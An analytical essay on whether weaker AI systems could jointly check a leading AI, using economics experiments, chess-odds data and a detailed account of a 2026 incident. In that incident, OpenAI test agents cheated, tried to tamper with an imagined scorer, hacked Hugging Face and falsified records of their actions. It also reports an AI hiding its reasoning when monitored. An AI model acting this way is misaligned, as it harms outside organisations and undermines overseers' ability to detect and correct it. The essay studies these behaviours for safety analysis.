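The stronger side in these experiments had very little time. Debates lasted three rounds, agents in the coding study had at most 20 turns, and price negotiations ended after 30 rounds. Wargames covered five simulated months, but the players only described their actions. No model had its own money or hardware to invest, and none could disable its overseer or wait for a better moment to act. Engels and colleagues told models to play the adversary, whereas a real superior system would choose its own goals and might practise in secret.

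With more time, a leader could also try again after a failure that did it little harm. Engels and colleagues give a formula by which overseers who face an independent 10 percent chance of losing control each month have less than a 50 percent chance of keeping it for seven months.

In three of the four games, the guard won as soon as it caught the leader, but a real coalition would still have to punish the leader. A leader that had spent several months buying chips, building factories and making allies might be able to ignore an accusation that everyone believed. However, those months would also give the coalition more evidence to examine than a single program or conversation. For example, it could investigate who had paid for the leader's new data centre, which the guards in Backdoor Code couldn't do.

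## Experiments on punishing a stronger player and on crowds against a champion

Economists have studied punishment by paying people to play games in which they can spend their own money to reduce another player's. In some of these games, certain players can inflict a larger loss than others for the same payment.

### People with unequal power to punish

Many of these experiments use a public goods game. Each player decides how much money to put into a common pot, and the experimenter increases the total and shares it out equally. The group earns most if everyone pays in, but each player earns more by keeping the money and free riding on the others.

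In *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010), people played a game in groups of four. After seeing what everyone had contributed, players could pay to cut one another's earnings. In two versions of the game, all four players did equal damage for each unit they spent. In four others, one player did more damage per unit than each of the others, by a margin that varied between versions.

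After Nikiforakis and colleagues adjusted for the average damage per unit of punishment, the unequal groups cooperated as well as the equal ones. Strong players contributed about as much as weak ones, punished more and earned more. They had less to fear from the others but do not seem to have free ridden because of it. However, players never learned who had punished them, so strong players could not retaliate against whoever had done it. A coalition punishing a leading AI would probably not have that protection.

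Even among equally strong players, the effect of punishment depends on how much damage it does. Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, varied how much each unit of punishment took from its target. Contributions rose with the damage, and cooperation broke down if punishment was too weak.

In some other experiments, groups tacitly left punishment to their strongest member, even when punishing cost that member money. This works well when the strongest member is policing the rest, but it leaves the group with no practice at punishing if the strongest member is the offender. *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups* studied unequal groups in which some members gained from contributing no matter what the others did. These groups were worse than ordinary ones at using sanctions to raise everyone's contributions,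 and they directed less of their punishment at the worst free riders.

Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, did let people retaliate when punished. Their 120 participants played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 50 rounds. Two players who cooperated earned 1 unit each, and two who defected earned nothing. If only one defected, that player gained 3 and the other lost 2. Either player could then pay 1 unit to punish the other. A weak player's punishment took 1 unit from its target, while a strong player's took 4. Everyone played one game against a partner of their own type and one against a partner of the other type.

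A player gains 2 units by defecting against a cooperating partner instead of cooperating. Punishment deters this if the expected loss is larger than the gain (p × C > G). A weak player's punishment takes only 1 unit, so it can't deter defection even if it always punishes. A strong player's takes 4, so it can if it punishes more than half the time. Strong players who had cooperated punished weak defectors in 59 percent of cases, for an average loss of about 2.4 units, slightly more than the gain. Weak players who had cooperated punished strong defectors in 31 percent of cases, for an average loss of about 0.3 units. Three weak players who all punished the same defector would take 3 units, which is more than the gain, but each game had only two players.

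Weak and strong players both cooperated more with strong partners. Weak players cooperated in 77 percent of rounds with a strong partner and 70 percent with a weak one. For strong players, the figures were 84 and 78 percent. This would make sense if people feared the larger penalty, but actually being punished did not improve anyone's behaviour in the next round. Strong players who had cheated a cooperating weak partner then cooperated 61 percent of the time if the partner punished them and 59 percent if it did not. Between two strong players, punishment backfired, and the cheater then cooperated 22 percent of the time if punished and 71 percent if not.

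Players punished by a strong partner retaliated in 21 to 24 percent of the cases where they could. Nobody retaliated against a weak partner, although opportunities to do so were rare. Strong players mostly seem to have ignored punishment from weak ones, which was safer for the weak players than retaliation but meant that their punishment achieved nothing. Bone and colleagues suggest that several people punishing together might do better, partly because the target may see a joint penalty as more legitimate.

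Bone and colleagues also let players sit out a round, to prevent strong players from coercing weak ones. Weak players did so in 19 percent of rounds against strong partners and 12 percent against weak ones. The victim in the opening case cannot opt out. The experiment therefore covers cheating by a stronger partner, and people might behave differently under coercion. The stakes were also tiny, since a strong player's punishment cost its target 24 pence.

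In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski tested something closer to coercion. They gave one randomly chosen member of each group the power to replace another member after every ten rounds. Almost half of those with this power became extortioners, who got the others to cooperate while cooperating less themselves.

### Language models that can pay to punish

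Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran public goods games in which seven AI agents played for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose whether to join a group that allowed sanctions. Agents in that group got another 20 tokens, which they could spend on rewarding or punishing one another. A reward cost 1 token and gave the target 1, while a punishment cost 1 token and took 3 from the target.

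The study compared traditional language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The human figures come from an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues with a similar design.

| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Punishments as a share of all sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 62 percent |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 6 percent |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 33 percent |
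| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 5 percent |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 percent |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 47 percent |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 42 percent |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 18 percent |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 7 percent |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 38 percent |

Every model preferred rewards to punishments, whereas people did the opposite. The reasoning models, which are generally better at mathematics and programming, tended to use punishments for a larger share of their sanctions than the traditional models did, and o3-mini's share rose with its reasoning effort. But GPT-4o punished less than its smaller version, two of the results for reasoning models come from single runs, and the shares don't measure how many sanctions each model used. It is therefore unclear from this experiment whether more capable models punish more. There is stronger evidence that the reasoning models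 contributed less, and more than half of the agents based on o1-mini and o1-preview were free riders.

The agents could have deterred free riding by spending few tokens. If all seven joined the group that allowed sanctions, an agent that kept its 20 tokens instead of contributing them gained about 15.4, but the other six could take 18 from it by spending 1 each. They may have been reluctant to punish because a punishment destroys 4 tokens in total, while a reward moves 1 from one agent to another. But if a leader makes threats, members that prefer rewards might end up giving it tokens to behave, which would give it a reason to threaten them again.

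Later studies give mixed results. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The option to punish did not increase cooperation at any size, and the models often punished those who contributed most. A coalition that behaved like this would discourage its most useful members. But in a simulation in *Bias Cascade* (2026), punishment worked much as it does among people. After some early punishment, contributions stayed higher without further punishment.

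The ten weaker systems would also need to write punishment into their pact. *Internal vs. External* (2026) had AI agents discuss what rules their group should follow. In 30 runs, the agents never proposed that members punish one another at their own expense. All the "penalties" they proposed were adjustments that an overseer or the simulation itself would carry out. An automated search that evolved rules by trial and error did produce peer punishment, so such a rule was possible. If the weaker systems drafted their own pact, they might likewise leave enforcement to an authority that does not exist, and their human principals would have to notice the omission.

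In both Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game and Teo's, all agents had the same power to punish, so the results can't show whether models would punish an agent that could hurt them more than they could hurt it. Most of the models tested are also much less capable than the best systems of late 2026.

### Two crowds against a world champion

Chess has a reliable measure of skill, and two games set thousands of ordinary players against one of the best in the world. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played the World team, more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries who voted online on each move. The team played whichever move got the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

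Several talented young players published recommendations for the World team, and participants analysed positions on a public forum, often with chess programs. For much of the game, the crowd followed the suggestions of one adviser, 15-year-old Irina Krush. The World's strength therefore came largely from finding good analysis and agreeing to use it, and thousands of extra voters did little to improve either. Because the forum was public, Kasparov could also read his opponents' plans.

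Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, faced a larger crowd in 2025 and only drew. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the World forced the draw after 32 moves by repeating the position. Five coaches, including a grandmaster, advised the team. Its members cast 508,000 votes in six weeks, about 16,000 per move, so on average about one in nine voted on each move.

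The World nearly lost early on. At move five, 35 percent of voters chose a move that would have given away a piece, and the move that won the vote was only 700 votes ahead. Dane Mattson, one of the coaches, told TarjeiJS that the players later became more organised. They began looking in advance for moves that might lose the game, and agreed on replies to what Carlsen was likely to play. A coalition of AIs might also need practice at working together, and it would not have time for that if the stronger AI could win with a single early action.

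Several differences might explain why Carlsen drew and Kasparov won. Carlsen's game was the first of its kind to use Chess960, according to The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*. This variant shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, which makes memorised openings much less useful. Chess programs had also improved. The ones people had at home in 1999 were probably weaker than Kasparov, but by 2025 a free program on a phone could beat Carlsen. TarjeiJS's account does not mention whether anyone on the World team used one. If some did, the draw may be due more to the programs' strength than to the crowd's judgement.

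One game is also very little evidence. A team that drew one game in four against Carlsen and lost the rest would still have a 25 percent chance of this result. The two matches show that a well-advised crowd can give a champion serious trouble, but not how much strength each additional member adds.

### How much material makes up for skill

A crowd playing a champion has more people choosing moves but no extra pieces. In games at odds, a single weaker player has a material advantage because the stronger player starts with pieces missing. These games are a useful comparison for a coalition that has more resources than the leader but less skill.

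Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, to play people at a handicap, such as starting without a knight. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2024) reports the results of Joel Benjamin, a former US champion rated about 2,480, in games where he had ten minutes plus three seconds per move. The Elo formula converts each score into the rating difference that would produce it in an ordinary game.

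| Piece missing | Estimated value in pawns | Benjamin's score | Equivalent rating difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | 10 percent | 374 points behind |
| Rook | 4 | 28 percent | 164 points behind |
| Queen | 8 | 94 percent | 478 points ahead |

When the program starts without a rook instead of a knight, it gives up about one more pawn's worth of material, and Benjamin does 210 rating points better. Removing the queen instead of the rook adds four pawns' worth and about 640 points. In these games, each extra pawn's worth of material made up for roughly 160 to 210 rating points. These figures are approximate because different versions of the program played at different handicaps.

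Games with more thinking time also suggest that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which people had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move and the program started without one of its rooks. The program won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. The report estimates that at this pace a fair opponent has a rating of about 2,400 if the program gives up a rook and 2,600 if it gives up a knight.

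The best chess programs have ratings of around 3,600, but these come from games against each other, so the scale is not quite the same as for people. By that rough comparison, an extra rook lets a player rated about 1,200 points lower score evenly against the program. Without the rook, the Elo formula would give the weaker player about one chance in a thousand.

Time to think helped people as much as three extra pawns. Without a rook, the program performed at 2,909 in fast games against leading grandmasters but only 2,321 in the slow games in Jerusalem, where it still moved quickly, a difference of about 600 points. Kaufman reports Benjamin's view that at knight odds a player mainly needs time to check that they haven't overlooked anything. A coalition might also gain a lot by slowing a confrontation down. But a chess program stays down a rook however long its opponent thinks, while a leading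 AI could use the delay to build more chips or improve itself.

A general rating is also a poor measure of how well a leader exploits particular opponents. At knight odds, David Navara beat an ordinary version of the program in March 2024, with six wins, two losses and two draws. That December, Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating, won one game, lost six and drew seven against a version trained for odds games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). The difference in score is equivalent to about 275 rating points, although the material odds were the same. Sadler, a grandmaster, explains that playing the best moves matters much less at odds than keeping the position tense, even if that means giving up more pawns. An AI that had practised against copies of its rivals might need fewer resources to beat them than its general test scores suggest.

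People can learn too. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best players at fast chess, was behind after his first day but finished ahead by 20 to 14. Nobody else even matched Leela's score at that speed.

Avoiding a loss was much easier than winning. In Jerusalem, the human players won 16 percent of the games at rook odds but won or drew 42 percent. Nobody won with an accuracy score below 97 percent, though some players lost with scores above 90. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players at fast chess, won two games at rook odds, drew five and lost seven. A coalition that only has to block the leader could count a draw as a success, but one that has to punish the leader may need something closer to a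 win.

### What a chess game cannot test

Kasparov and Carlsen could plan privately, but their opponents could see the whole board and every move. A coalition might not know how many chips the leader has or whether it is preparing an attack.

The rules also protect the weaker side. Even a very good program can't move twice in a row or take control of its opponent's extra rook. But a leading AI that broke into its rivals' computers could take over the coalition's extra resources. Estimates of a rook's value assume that its owner controls it until the other side captures it legally.

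Neither champion could bribe the World's coaches or shut down its forum. But voting created a weak point, and in 1999 one participant claimed to have stuffed the ballot for the World's 51st move. A leader with money and millions of copies of itself could do this on a much larger scale, or target the few advisers whom most members trust.

Chess handicaps the crowd in one way that a real conflict might not. Carlsen's 143,000 opponents had to share one set of pieces and make one move at a time, whereas ten AI systems could act in ten places at once.

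## What deployed systems show about leads and about agents in groups

Outsiders know much less about how far ahead the leading AI developer is than about the gap between two chess players, whose ratings are public. They can usually test only the models that developers release.

### How large present leads are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one capabilities index. In October 2025 it estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Neither estimate covers the models of late 2026.

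Under the lag formula, if effectiveness doubled every four months, the leader's units would be about 1.7 times as effective as those of a follower three months behind and about 3.4 times as effective as those of one seven months behind. Both multiples are below the 4 that a leader with 20 percent of the world's computing power would need to beat everyone else under Lanchester's linear law.

The pace may have changed since then. In remarks quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Christiano said that recent reports from Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, fit a pace of progress that had roughly doubled over the previous 6 to 12 months, even after allowing for diminishing returns and limited computing power. METR had found that Anthropic's internal data agreed with the public benchmarks, which Christiano called very noisy. Mowshowitz thought anyone following the field would have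 expected this finding.

If effectiveness now doubled every two months and the followers stayed as many months behind, the two multiples would rise to 2.8 and 11. A seven-month lead would then be enough under the linear law, but not under the square law, which requires a multiple of 16. A coalition that included closer rivals would be stronger. The followers may also have sped up and now be fewer months behind.

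Comparisons of released models can miss the strongest systems. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a research model that it never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this model as highly capable and similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. By July 19, OpenAI was also running a different internal model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September. This second model and Astra differed in their later training, so the internal model was not simply a finished Astra awaiting release. Measuring OpenAI's lead by its public models that summer would still have left out at least two systems.

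### How 700 agents came to attack Hugging Face

That July, agents based on the research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. OpenAI had the right to redact their report, but they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note in the text.

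OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to isolate them from one another. By accident, an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the targets were impossible to break into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed that others were using the same server to install software. On the evening of July 8, one agent left a request for help there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages, and by the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

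The agents soon found a way to work out the correct answer to any task. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find clues about how the scorer worked.

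The agents kept cheating even though they expected a sanction, and the threat gave them a reason to attack the means of detection. At least 20 percent showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent falsified small parts of them. If a coalition threatens a leader with punishment, the leader may also have a reason to attack whatever the coalition uses to monitor it.

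Early on July 11, one agent found a way to extract information from Hugging Face's systems, and another confirmed that it worked. Hundreds of agents then stopped their other work to help. About 700 joined the attack, including over 90 percent of the 533 that had already been on the message board for several hours. Since almost every agent active on the board at the time joined, most of the other 500 were probably absent rather than opposed.

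Many of the agents knew the attack was outside their instructions. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 were following an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

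### Cooperation among copies

Wijk and colleagues did not notice the free riding that the models of collective punishment predict. Agents shared their discoveries even when this did not help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail. Other agents recruited volunteers for these experiments and sometimes pressured them. One agent was reluctant to give up its very large budget of remaining work, but the others persuaded it to end its run for an experiment.

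Cooperation was easier here than it would be among rival AI systems. Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing the answer, so they thought they had little to lose. OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, and about 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of it. Ten systems controlled by different companies would have more to lose by helping one another and less reason to expect help in return.

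The agents also organised themselves quickly. One of them sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active, and many of the agents it chose passed work on to others. The agents developed ways to claim a task, ask others to wait and veto a plan, but these did not always work. For example, one agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead.

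On July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys so that others could check who wrote them. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, though at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A coalition of AIs would need similar tools to stop the leader from giving false orders in a member's name. The agents built theirs within five days of starting the message board, but only after an impersonation had caused trouble.

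During the attack, these copies came close to being one agent in Carlsmith's sense, although nobody had told them to work together. But they overwrote one another's files, ignored requests to wait and got into conflicts. A leader with thousands of copies might have some of the same problems, at least until it had practised coordinating them.

### Objections but no alarm

A few agents did object. One decided the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another used stolen credentials but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because it thought that would be unethical. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the other agents for consent. One of them vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the third agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed the email had probably taken part in the attack.

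No agent alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents thought reporting was not their task, while others saw no easy way to reach anyone and did not look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, although the agents there were the ones carrying out the attack.

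If the agents had decided independently, the fact that none of about 1,200 reported would suggest that each had less than about a 0.25 percent chance of reporting. But most of them were copies of one model, so their silence is closer to a single observation. It is also weak evidence of what they would have done if they had been given a clear instruction to report, as in *The Sentinel's Dilemma*, and an easy way to do so.

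About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were based on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is weak evidence about how rival AIs would behave, because the same company trained both models. Nobody knows whether an AI from another developer would have joined, stayed out or informed Hugging Face.

According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, systems from several laboratories have independently attacked outside organisations, and Britain's AI Security Institute accidentally launched an attack while testing a leading model. Anthropic's Mythos model, for example, mistook the real internet for a simulated one. The behaviour is therefore not confined to one company. Because the attacks were separate, they can't show whether AIs from different companies would cooperate.

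### How the attack ended

Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that an AI analysis had ranked as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut them down, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signals. In late May, a team at OpenAI had already seen an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's technical report describes what followed:

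| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Agents were using the software server as a message board and to probe the network | Let the test continue |
| July 5 | Agents had gained administrator control of the server | Took it offline, then resumed testing on July 7 with new restrictions |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
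| July 19 | A monitoring tool had flagged unusual activity linked to the server | Investigated and stopped the hacking test |
| July 20 | The agents held credentials that Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken | Informed Hugging Face and began to contain the agents |

The main failure in June was therefore one of judgement. Responders found the message board, but the people in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not realise what it meant. A coalition that notices a leader's preparations could make the same mistake, especially if each sign looks like an ordinary technical fault. The cleanup also gained very little time, since OpenAI wiped the old message board on July 6 and agents had started a new one by July 8. The company had trained the research model while an earlier board was in use, so its copies may have learned to look for one.

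Stopping the agents took longer than identifying them. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving this family of models, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model behind the attack. On July 29 it shut down another version it had since found. Records agents leave behind can also be dangerous. On July 19, agents based on a different model found material from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator control of the server.

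OpenAI owned the computers and could switch the agents off once it understood what was happening. The agents rarely seemed to think about hiding from people, although they often tried to get past automatic security checks. A leader trying to survive could spread copies across computers that its opponents did not control, so finding every copy would probably take longer than nine days.

The incident was therefore far from a contest with a decisively superior AI. According to 80,000 Hours, Christiano thinks it unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles or try to seize full control. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called it a major warning shot and said it might be the last.

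### Using AI to catch AI

Hugging Face had some success using AI against the attackers. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. SecurityBrief UK explains that a language model separates important signals from routine activity in the company's security records, and that a combination of such signals revealed the break-in. AI agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the attackers had done and which of their actions were decoys. According to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*, this took hours instead of days.

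Hugging Face first tried to use commercial AI models for the investigation, but their safety filters wrongly flagged its evidence as an attempt to cause harm and blocked the work. It then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. This supports Naam's view that wide access to AI can help defenders. GLM 5.2 was probably less capable than the research model behind the attack, but it only had to read the traces the attackers had left. A coalition member that depended entirely on other companies' models might be unable to use them in an emergency.

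Detection came too late to prevent serious damage. The agents went from running commands on one of Hugging Face's machines to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face shut them out about two days after the first successful intrusion. The agents might have had time to destroy its systems if they had tried.

Some much simpler defences also held for a while. Hugging Face's website rejected some agents as bots, and some dataset owners never answered the agents' requests for access. One agent proposed a change to a private Hugging Face code repository under a misleading description, but the change was never merged. People and simple software can refuse a far more capable agent if it needs their approval. These refusals did not stop the attack, because the agents found other routes that needed no approval.

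Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on AI to investigate the incident. They used about $400,000 in computing credits, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts, and it wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. They say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without it. But GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that would worry a coalition. In an early search for deception, it missed the agents' falsified records. In a later search, it found 96 transcripts with falsified actions but missed a case the investigators already knew about. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators found no case in which it lied to them, but they could not rule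 it out. Its mistakes fit Goel and colleagues' finding that AI judges are lenient towards similar models, although nobody compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a reviewer from another company.

The investigators learned so much about the agents' motives because the agents reasoned openly. Even agents that falsified records of their actions made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning. But visible reasoning may become less useful as evidence. Hindustan Times reports that GPT-6 Astra can fill its visible reasoning with unrelated text and still answer a question correctly. In tests of whether it would take destructive actions, it hid much of its thinking, most of all when it knew someone was monitoring it.

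OpenAI is also working on "confessions", in which a model first earns a reward for completing a task and then a separate one for truthfully reporting how it did so. In tests, the confessions were overwhelmingly truthful, even when the model had broken the rules. This could help a developer monitor its own system, but the other members of a coalition would still have to trust that developer to train the system properly and to tell them what it had confessed.
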